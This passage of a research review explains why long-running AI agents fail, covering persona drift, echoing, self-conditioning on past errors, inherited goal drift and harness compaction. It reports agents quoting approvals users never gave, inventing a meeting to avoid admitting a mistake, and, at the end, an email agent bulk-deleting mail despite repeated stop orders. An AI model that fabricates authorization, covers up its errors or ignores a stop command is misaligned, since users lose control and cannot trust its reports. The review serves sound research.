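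People and models are most alike in how they infer a source. People must rely on detail, style and plausibility because their memories have no labels. Models do have labels, but Ye and colleagues' probes suggest that style outweighs a label when the two conflict. Both are therefore likely to attribute a sentence to whoever it sounds like, and should make the most errors when sources are similar.

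The biggest difference between human memory and an agent's context is that the context is a written record. People reconstruct a memory each time they recall it and may lose the original for good. If an agent's context is complete, its mistakes must come from how the model uses the text. These mistakes are also easier to correct, because a quotation from the record can show who wrote a sentence if the labels are right.

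Compaction makes an agent's context more like human memory, because the summary may include inferences that nobody stated, as with the burned document in the spy story. Suppose the shop's owner wrote that the prices looked high, but the summary reads, "The owner wants lower prices." The agent can't discover the mistake by rereading the summary. Research on how people remember the gist of a conversation may therefore be more relevant to an agent working from a summary than to one with its full history.

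People use traces of mental effort to recognize their own ideas. A model's reasoning text looks like a written version of those traces, but this parallel is less certain. The "it had to be you" effect suggests that agents should misattribute their own messages more often when the reasoning behind them is missing, as happens in some systems that delete earlier reasoning. One result weakly supports this prediction. Qwen3.8-27B recognized far fewer of its own messages after Li and colleagues removed the reasoning block in front of them. But that block was empty, so the model was responding to the format, not to any trace of effort. A proper test would compare the same messages with and without the reasoning that produced them.

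Theories of confabulation fit some agent failures well. Schnider's patients picked pictures from an earlier series, and Wang and Sun's models, asked for the latest value in a category, mostly gave earlier values from the same category. In both cases the answer was real but out of date. The causes may be unrelated, since Schnider's theory involves a specific brain mechanism, while the models' errors could follow from old and new values competing for attention.

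Failed checking fits therealjhuber's case less neatly, because Claude was able to check but didn't do so every time. It searched for the attack it had described, found nothing and withdrew the claim, then made it again twelve minutes later. Johnson calls courts, journalists, auditors and scientists "our cultural frontal lobes" because they check claims that individuals can't be relied on to check for themselves. A harness could do the same for an agent by comparing its claims with the log, whether or not the agent checks them itself.

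### Whether "confabulation" is the right word

Many people call any false statement by a language model a hallucination. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that he preferred "confabulation" and pointed out that people do it constantly. A confabulation is a fluent, plausible account that fills a gap, which is closer to what a model produces when a tool returns nothing and the model reports results anyway. A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and a model answering a question from text doesn't perceive anything in the ordinary sense.

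Some researchers object to borrowing clinical terms at all. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleague Kristoffer Nielbo argued in 2023 that "hallucination" is inaccurate when applied to AI and stigmatizes people who have real hallucinations. The objection about stigma could also apply to "confabulation", which is a symptom of serious brain damage.

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater object instead that "confabulation" implies something exceptional happens when a model says something false, although it produces both true and false sentences by predicting the next token. They are right about the basic process, but different errors still call for different remedies. A model may fail to use a correct answer in its context, or it may invent an answer when none is available. People, too, probably use many of the same processes for true and false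 memories.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford use "confabulation" in a narrower technical sense, for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that the model gives a different one when asked again. This definition makes confabulation measurable, but it has little to do with the clinical meaning. A patient may repeat the same false story for weeks, and an agent that reads its own false statement at every step may also keep repeating it.

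The main difficulty with applying "confabulation" to the failures of long-running agents is that the term rules out an intention to deceive. Doctors can often support that judgment with evidence of a brain injury, a memory test and the patient's apparent sincerity. There is no comparable evidence for the case in which Claude Fable 5.1 quoted an approval that its user never wrote. Calling this confabulation assumes that the model was confused, when it may have been looking for a way around a restriction. "Source confusion" would also assume an honest mistake here. "Misattributed approval" describes what the transcript shows without assuming a cause.

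## The view that the assigned role gives way to another

Unlike the people studied in research on human memory, who each have one identity but may be wrong about which words were theirs, a language model starts without a single identity. It first learns to predict text by all kinds of authors, so it can continue a pirate's monologue or a bank's terms and conditions. Developers then train it further to write as one character, a helpful AI assistant, and whoever deploys it may assign it a job, such as shopkeeper, in the prompt. According to the third explanation of agents' failures, this further training and the prompt only weakly constrain which character the model writes as, and under some conditions it starts writing as a different one.

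*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes an argument by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist for why the assigned role might only weakly constrain a model. According to this argument, the assistant is a fictional character that developers never fully define, so the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training data.

With the resulting persona drift, an agent may stop writing as an AI assistant, as Claudius did when it claimed to be human, or it may drop an unusual job and go back to acting as an ordinary assistant. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment in which models gradually stopped following the constraints users had set and returned to their default way of answering.

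### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, for instance how it views people who take credit for others' work. Another model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers discarded those that weren't. For each role, they then averaged the activations in a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers to get a role vector.

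They also collected answers to the same questions from the model behaving normally, and averaged those activations too. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of all the role vectors)

The second term includes only roles that the model played fully, without mentioning that it was an AI. A model's position on the axis at a given moment is the dot product ⟨h, v⟩ of its activations h with the axis v. A high value means that the activations resemble those of the default assistant.

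Lu and colleagues also left out the default assistant and computed the direction along which the role vectors differed most. This direction closely matched the axis in all three models, with roles like reviewer and consultant at one end and roles like bard and ghost at the other. When they added the default assistant, it fell near the extreme of the reviewer and consultant end, beyond nearly all such roles. For these models, then, the main difference between characters is how much they resemble the assistant.

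To test whether the axis affects behavior, the researchers steered the models by adding a multiple of v to their activations during text generation. Normally, a model with a professional role still admits to being an AI. When Qwen was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it named the Alibaba lab that developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo, and in the role of a debugger it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama invented human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma mostly invented nonhuman ones. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

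These biographies closely resemble Claudius's claim to be human, and another experiment suggests why the replacement role might be a person. Lu and colleagues steered two base models, trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, towards the assistant end. The models increasingly described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant seems to be built largely from such human characters, with the idea of being an AI added later. If that idea loses its influence, the model may revert to the role of a helpful human professional.

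A model may keep part of its default assistant character when it plays someone else. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke down the activations of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, into features that each have a recognizable effect on its writing. They compared the default assistant with four assigned characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories the model wrote. The assigned characters kept a core of the assistant's features and added their own, while the story characters lacked this core. An assigned role may therefore be a layer on top of the assistant, which would make it easy for the model to fall back to the assistant.

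Danilov and colleagues also found features that distinguish the detached assistant from a more immersed way of writing. When a user expressed strong emotion, these features sometimes became active even without a role prompt, and the assistant's replies became bizarre and theatrical. Gemma switched to this mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B shifted over several turns.

### What moves a model along the axis

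Lu and colleagues had each of their three models hold 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics, with another language model playing the user. The models stayed near their default in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The pattern was the same whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

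The researchers then tried to predict, from the text of each user message, where the next reply would fall on the axis. The share of variation that the predictions accounted for (R²) was 0.53 to 0.77 for the reply's position, but only 0.10 for its change from the previous reply. The model's position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written and much less on where the model was before. But users write in response to earlier replies, so some influence of the model's earlier positions may be hidden in their messages.

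Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the default. Emotional confessions and demands to say what being a model feels like moved them away from it. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. Qwen moved away from the default when the user asked about the broker's background, and back toward it when the user asked ordinary how-to questions. After enough how-to questions, Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had answered the earlier unethical requests every time.

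In Lu and colleagues' study, how far models moved from their default role depended mostly on the topic. "Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because it suggests that small movements add up over time. The finding is reassuring for a coding agent that reads little except test results and files. It is less reassuring when two agents write to each other overnight, as Claudius and its manager did, because each agent's message serves as the other's user message. The two could lead each other away from the default role, with no one asking for a checklist that would bring them back.

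### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to hold models in place. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations at certain layers according to the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose that v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the model's position is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and raises the position to exactly 5. Everything in h that has nothing to do with the axis stays the same. The researchers set τ near the assistant's typical position and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

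They tested capping with 1,100 prompts that tell the model to be someone who would willingly answer a harmful question. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% when the model received the harmful question alone. Capping cut the rate by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that leaving the assistant character causes some of the harmful behavior. It is weaker evidence about agents, since these prompts were designed to push the models out of character.

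### Agents that take their partner's part

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied a failure that occurs without any such pressure. They define echoing as an agent abandoning its assigned identity and taking on its conversational partner's. In their main experiments, a customer agent and a seller agent negotiated over a hotel room, a car or industrial supplies. Each had its own instructions, tools and goals, and saw only the other's messages. The researchers paired each of 22 customer models with three sellers, for 66 configurations, and ran more than 2,500 conversations.

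In one of them, a hotel agent confirmed a room at $140 for a Mr. Smith. The customer agent, which had just booked the room under that name, answered "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" and said it looked forward to welcoming him to the hotel. Another customer agent, running on OpenAI's o3, was supposed to buy supplies but sent the supplier a formal offer to sell 100,000 battery cells at $3.20 each.

| Customer agent's model | Conversations with echoing |
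|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the kind of deal |
| GPT-4o | 17–58%, depending on the kind of deal |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the kind of deal |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the kind of deal |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |

GPT-4o judged the conversations and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. The true rates may be higher, because three other judge models found echoing in 38% to 46% of a sample where GPT-4o found it in 28%.

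Models that reasoned before replying echoed only slightly less often than the others, in 32.8% of conversations compared with 37.7%, and more reasoning effort made no difference. In the reasoning traces that Shekkizhar and colleagues examined, agents rarely checked their own role. Clearer prompts didn't solve the problem either. The most explicit one told the customer agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's business success, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed about two-thirds of the time.

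The researchers then made agents state their role in a field with every message, and echoing fell to 9%. They tried this only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models, so the figure can't be compared directly with averages that include Gemini. Appending a reminder to the agent's own earlier messages backfired. One customer agent wrote like the hotel and then copied the reminder "You are a customer agent" into the message it sent.

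About 93% of all conversations ended in a completed deal, so an operator who counted only completed deals would miss the problem. But Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in completed conversations, so their data can't show whether echoing makes a deal more likely to fail. Echoing doesn't always hurt the customer. When a car dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a Toyota and $500 more for a backup camera, the customer's agent replied, as if it were the seller, that it could include the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the dealer's agent accepted.

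Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and the researchers suspect that attention to the instructions had weakened by then. But deals also close at about that point. Conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average, and the remark to Mr. Smith is a confirmation, which one party has to write near the end. The experiments don't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its stage.

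### Copying the partner or falling back on the assistant

Customer agents echoed more often than seller agents did, but the rates should be similar if agents simply copied whoever they were talking to. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that models mostly learn to serve people, as a booking agent or sales assistant does, and rarely to be served. A customer agent that offers further help may therefore have reverted to the assistant role it was trained for. The same would apply to a patient agent in their medical test that began to interpret its own blood sugar readings for the doctor.

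The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers picked three sellers that they describe as low-echoing. A better test would have two customer agents talk to each other. If one of them still offered to finalize a booking, it couldn't have copied this from its partner. The result would affect the choice of remedy, because activation capping moves a model towards the assistant. Capping could have stopped Claudius from claiming to be human, but it might make a customer agent even more likely to act like the hotel.

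Message roles may also contribute. In its reasoning, one customer agent wrote about "the user" who wanted a room, and it planned to report the details back, though there was no such user in the conversation. The hotel's messages presumably reached the agent under the user label, and models learn to treat whoever has it as someone to serve.

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) changed only these labels. In its simulations, one model played a client with an invented background and another gave advice. A program recorded who wrote each message, then relabeled the whole history as SELF and PARTNER from the point of view of the agent about to write. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with a standard history, depending on the two models, and in none with the relabeled history.

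Relabeling reduced but did not eliminate drift in the clients' personas, which Luo and Laban measured by repeatedly asking about the client's worries, emotions and motives and comparing the answers with those given at the start. The reduction was substantial on some measures, up to three-quarters of a standard deviation, but for one model relabeling had no reliable effect on motives. Taking on the partner's role and gradually losing one's own character therefore seem to be partly separate problems, and the first may come more from confusion about who is speaking than from a loosely held role. But labels can't be the only cause, since Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents apparently already had their own messages under the assistant label, and many echoed anyway.

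### Whether short chats predict long jobs

Lu and colleagues' conversations had at most 15 turns, and the negotiations were about as short. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the view on long unattended work. They collected 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex, one of which had 9,643 agent steps. At various points, they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favorite programming language, and discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it matched the answer of the usual cautious assistant, which says it has no preferences.

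In the 9,643-step session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler. The drop appeared after a single step in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by step 25 in Sonnet 4.6, and it did not grow over the thousands of steps that followed. Compaction neither removed nor worsened it. Text from a shuffled or unrelated session had about the same effect, so the cause appears to be working text in general rather than something that builds up over one long job.

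The shift was also mild. The models nearly always answered correctly when asked who they were. Some of the other questions arguably have an honest answer that counts as drift. For example, models that had just read a record of hours of debugging were asked whether they had ever debugged a frustrating problem. Judges from five model families disagreed about the direction of Claude Sonnet 5's average shift across all 57 sessions, although they agreed that some models shifted more than others. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01. Most of the models were reading a transcript that a different model had produced, which is not quite the same as being an agent in the middle of its own job.

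Ding and colleagues also steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis after such a session. Its activations returned towards the default, but its answers did not become more assistant-like and their scores fell slightly. The axis therefore doesn't capture everything that changes in a model during long work. By contrast, a short exchange reminding the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences brought nearly all models close to the top score. For Sonnet 4.5, the effect lasted at least 20 more turns.

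A business agent can keep its identity and still stop doing its job. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, studied teams of ten or twelve agents with roles such as planner, verifier and executor. On simulated company workflows, when only a prompt defined the roles, a judge found 67% to 73% of turns consistent with them. In a pilot analysis, the further a message departed from its agent's role, the more it tended to resemble another agent's (a correlation of 0.76). This is partly expected, because most work outside one agent's job belongs to another agent on the team. A verifier that starts planning may also be overstepping its authority without being confused about its identity.

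These studies give little reason to think that an agent loses its role just because it has been running for days. The content it reads probably matters more. A shop agent's conversations with customers are closer to the topics Lu and colleagues found risky than a coding agent's work is, especially once people argue with the shop agent about what it is. But Claudius described its conversation with the nonexistent Sarah before anyone objected.

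### What this leaves unexplained about misattributed messages

This view explains how an agent comes to write a user's line at all, which probes for message roles could not. A model that can voice many characters can also voice the user. Models can also change voices quickly. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tested a model on an argument between two AI speakers about whether they were conscious. The model's internal representation of which statements were true flipped back and forth with the speaker, which the paper interprets as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows.

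Still, the assigned role didn't really give way in Dwyer's case. Claude wrote one instruction as Dwyer, then carried it out as a coding assistant, and was still answering as the assistant when it insisted that Dwyer had written the message. If Claude had taken on Dwyer's character, it would more likely have kept giving instructions. An ability to switch voices also doesn't explain why the model later attributed the sentence to the wrong person, which requires another failure, either in how the model tracks speakers or in how the harness recorded the message. The echoing agents made the reverse error, since they wrote like their partners but are not reported to have attributed their own sentences to them.

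The setting of the reported cases also counts against this view. Nearly all the reported false user messages come from coding agents, and coding is one of the two topics on which the models Lu and colleagues studied stayed closest to their default. Claude may behave differently from those older open models, none of which reasoned before answering. Researchers could test this view by recording an open coding agent's activations just before it writes a message in the user's name. If the activations are still at the assistant end of the axis, a loosened role probably did not produce the message.

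## The view that the agent's own earlier output misleads it

In Dwyer's first case, a single false sentence in the conversation, "Please deploy", was enough to make publishing the draft a sensible next step. According to the fourth explanation, many failures of long-running agents develop this way. Everything an agent writes becomes part of its later input, so a mistake that would do little harm in a single answer can affect hundreds of later ones.

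The assistant label doesn't distinguish a checked fact from a guess. At step 10, an agent may write that a payment has probably cleared. At step 20, it leaves out the "probably", and by step 50 the statement appears in several notes and messages that seem to confirm one another.

An agent's record can mislead it in three ways. The agent may treat an earlier guess as fact. It may make new mistakes because the record is full of old ones. Or it may infer its goal from what the record shows it doing, even if its instructions give a different goal.

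### A delivery that never arrived

Suppose the shop agent has ordered 40 cases of sparkling water. On Monday morning, the courier's website lists the order as out for delivery. At step 10, the agent writes "40 cases received Monday" in its stock file, although nobody has confirmed that the cases arrived.

At step 18, a customer complains that the fridge is empty. The agent answers that the water must be in the storeroom and asks a staff member to restock. At step 27, the staff member reports that the storeroom is empty too, and the agent decides that the courier left the water at reception. At step 35, the supplier apologizes by email for a delay and promises delivery on Thursday, but the agent assumes the email is about another order. At step 50, the harness compacts the context into a summary that includes the line "40 cases received Monday, now missing," and the agent then reports a theft.

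Each explanation is reasonable if the stock file is correct. The agent's mistake is to count its own note as evidence, when the note adds nothing to what the courier's website showed. Suppose that 70% of orders with this status have arrived by the time the agent writes its note, which makes the odds 7 to 3. Suppose also that an empty fridge is ten times as likely if the water has not arrived. After the complaint, the odds that it has arrived should be

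7/3 × 1/10 ≈ 0.23

or a probability of about 19%. But if the agent reads its note as a report from someone who is right 95% of the time, it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The odds are then about 4.4, and the probability is 82%. The empty storeroom, if it is equally strong evidence, should lower this to about 31%. If the agent has meanwhile written a second note about water in the storeroom and counts that as well, the probability rises to 89%.

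The numbers are invented, and a model doesn't explicitly calculate like this. But the example shows why an agent may not correct itself if it writes down an explanation for each contradiction. People who confabulate similarly fill gaps with plausible accounts. A better note would have been "out for delivery at 9:00 according to the courier, arrival not confirmed."

Some of the recorded cases look similar. In therealjhuber's session, the withdrawn claim about a prompt injection presumably stayed in the context, which may be why Claude repeated it. Claudius's invented meeting with security let it drop a false claim without admitting a mistake. A model may more easily produce a false explanation that fits the record than admit that the record is wrong. However, this view does little to explain where the first false statement comes from. Claudius, for example, is not known to have mentioned Sarah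 in anything it wrote earlier.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether a record full of mistakes makes new mistakes more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

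The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. If the model had recorded 60 instead of 57 and the next number was −31, 29 counted as correct. A single early error therefore couldn't lower all the later scores by itself, but the scores still fell as the runs went on.

This could have been an effect of context length, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is the effect of a long context. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to a history of the same length. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

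Larger models were less affected by length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers in their history were correct. But their accuracy also fell as the number of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a record of wrong answers with another wrong answer.

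Serval instead planted a single error, adding 10 to the entry number in one of Qwen3-8B's own answers at about step 100 of the ledger test. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number and was still off by 10 about 20 steps later. It still added 1 correctly each time, just as the shop agent reasoned correctly from a false stock file. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, the model returned to the correct number within two steps in all 20 runs.

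These tasks are much simpler than an agent's work, so Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' annotations of failed agent runs, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store), and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of simulated household tasks). These estimates are rough, since an agent that keeps rephrasing the same unsuccessful search may be copying its earlier attempts or may have no better idea.

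### Answering before the request is complete

People rarely give all the details of a request at once, so a model that answers early has to guess the rest. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens to those guesses. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving math problems, and split each into pieces. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one math problem, the user first asked how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then added in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

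All 15 models did worse when the instruction was split across several messages than when they received it all at once, by 39% on average. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording did not cause the drop. Splitting the instruction across messages made the models' best runs only somewhat worse, but it more than doubled the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction.

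On the coding and math tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when they first proposed a solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they first did so in the last fifth. Since a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, models that answered early had more attempts and still did worse. Laban and Hayashi suspect that the models made assumptions in their early solutions and failed to drop them when the user supplied the real details. Correct programs were also 27% longer when the user gave the details gradually, possibly because the models kept adding to old drafts. But the researchers did not control when a model first answered, so some other difference between the conversations could explain part of the gap.

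In a further, more direct experiment, the user repeated all the pieces in one final message after the gradual conversation, and the model had another chance to answer. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
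| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then the full list | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Although the final message contained everything GPT-4o needed, the model scored 14 points lower than when it received the list without the earlier conversation, so something in that conversation was still misleading it.

The conversation also included the user's messages, so the model's own replies may not have been the cause. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the two called Li and colleagues above) separated the effects of the two. The researchers repeated the test with five models, two of them recent, and all five again did worse when the instruction came in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop in score ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, with Grok 4.5 at 0.164. The researchers then replayed the conversations, keeping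 the user's messages but replacing every reply except the last with "Acknowledged."

This raised the average score by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software functions but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, presumably because the earlier drafts had contained useful work. Among tasks scored as right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Repeating "Acknowledged" until each reply had its original length made almost no difference, so the benefit didn't come from a shorter context.

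Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final score, although most replacements changed nothing. Some of these improvements are probably luck. They tried about six replacements per conversation, and when they reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times. Harmful replies appeared at almost any point in a conversation, so deleting the oldest or the newest text would not reliably remove them.

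In ordinary conversations, users change the subject, which could limit how much a model's earlier replies mislead it. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write replies within 150 real ChatGPT conversations. A Claude model then judged whether an earlier reply had misled GPT-5.2, and found that one had in 104 of 729 replies (14.3%). In 27 of those 104, GPT-5.2 repeated a false claim from an earlier reply or treated it as true.

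When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 problems they retested disappeared. They conclude that the content of the replies had caused the problems, not the length. This test is weaker than it seems, because a model can't repeat a false fact that is no longer in its context. A more revealing result is that GPT-5.2 responded to the unrelated text by apologizing to the user and writing that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies." It had written none of that text, but the assistant label on the text led it to accept responsibility. This is source confusion in the opposite direction from Dwyer's case.

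### Taking over a goal from the record

An agent can also infer its goal from its record. In goal drift, an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal in its instructions. Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) studied this with an agent that manages a simulated hedge fund over many steps. In one example, its instructions are to maximize profit, while emails and news reports urge it to consider the environment. No stock serves both goals. According to *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), several models in that study drifted, mainly because they continued the patterns in their context.

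Menon and colleagues tested newer models in the same simulation. They measured drift at each step as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T

where A is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. If the agent has $80 million of a $100 million budget in the right stocks and $20 million in the wrong ones, its drift is 0.2. An agent that has gone over to the other goal completely scores 1.

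Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted away from profit under pressure from the emails. In one run, it identified the stock with the highest expected growth, then bought a different one because of environmental criticism. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, showed almost no drift.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, and run for 10 steps. The instructions still called for maximum profit, but the record showed 30 steps of increasingly green investment. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the emails, now continued the drift and generally increased it. Qwen wrote of "our commitment to sustainability", although its instructions contained no such commitment. With reasoning switched on, Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1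 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

All the models inherited the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different run might have produced different results. They also inherited that run's investments, and their drift scores stayed high until they sold these, even if they had the right goal. This matters most in a variant where the instructions told the agent to reduce emissions first and pursue profit later. Most models that took over in the profit phase put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old green ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions said to use the whole budget, but it could also be ordinary caution about selling.

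In another experiment, each model continued from a record of its own actions. The model maximized profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimizing emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximizing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude with reasoning did so in most runs. In one run it wrote, "OH NO! I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" It had actually followed the instructions it had at the time, but it had no way to know this because its context contained only the new instructions.

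A model's tendency to obey its system prompt did not reliably predict whether it would resist an inherited goal. When a user directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the models most easily misled by the record. Unlike a user's contradiction, which is a visible conflict between two instructions, the record contains no competing instruction, only past decisions that look normal.

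The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had orders to put insured patients first. Most models recovered after taking over from a drifted agent, and only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. This task was simpler, since the agent only had to sort a queue, and it could correct the whole queue at the next step.

### How far newer models correct their own errors

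One objection to this view is that it describes a weakness of older models, because newer ones reason before they answer and notice errors. Sinha and colleagues' own results support this objection. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. The researchers offer two possible reasons: reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving the task rather than continuing the text, and the harness had removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh.

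Telling a model to think or check its work was less effective. Gemma 3 models that wrote out their steps on request still made more errors after a faulty history. When the researchers told models to verify their previous total at every turn, Gemma improved at first but filled its context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

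Reasoning also helped much less in the other experiments. When Laban and Hayashi revealed instructions gradually, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as other models. The two reasoning models' replies were about a third longer on average, which gave them more room for assumptions. In the hedge fund experiment, reasoning helped Claude adopt a new goal when the earlier record was its own, but it didn't ensure full recovery when the record came from GPT-4o-mini.

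The difference may lie in whether the model can safely ignore its earlier output. The reasoning traces that Sinha and colleagues inspected never referred back to earlier answers. An addition task allows this because the model can work from the numbers, which are all still in the context. An agent can't ignore its record so easily, because the record may be its only evidence that it placed an order. Compaction may have removed any other evidence it had. Chen and colleagues' experiments with planted errors also suggest that models are less likely to challenge a false step in their own reasoning than the same step under another label.

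Newer models seem to be improving. GPT-5.6 Luna lost the least performance of the five models in the 2026 repetition of Laban and Hayashi's test, and GPT-5.1 resisted nearly every attempt to pass on a goal. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training a model to imitate its own answers to complete instructions can largely close the gap for requests that arrive in pieces. The method worked for five models, at least two of them small, in tests with about 100 instructions per task. None of these studies followed an agent for days, so they can't show whether occasional corrections keep pace with the errors that accumulate in a long job.

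Another approach is to store guesses and facts differently. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, had agents keep a structured description of the current situation, with a source and a degree of confidence for each entry. In the shop, the entry for the water would name the courier's website as its source. Before the agent saves a change, a separate check tests it for contradictions with other entries and with what the agent has observed. The system outperformed every rival method on four benchmarks with each of three models, by up to 23% on ALFWorld, and the check contributed to the gain. But the agent decides how to respond when the check finds a contradiction, so an agent that can explain away the supplier's email might also explain away the contradiction.

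## The view that the surrounding software loses or mislabels the record

According to the fifth explanation, in many apparent lapses the model responds sensibly to the text it receives, but the harness has removed part of the record or attached the wrong name to it. The shop agent that reported a theft had the supplier's email in its context and explained it away. If the harness had cut that email, the same report would have been a fair conclusion from the remaining text.

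Such a failure looks like disobedience or forgetfulness to the user, who can often scroll up and still see the text that is missing from the model's context.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her email. By her account, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which, she says, the agent lost her instruction.

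Her screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old mail in bulk, one of them under the comment "Nuclear option". At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the commands continued. She then ran to the computer and killed the processes.

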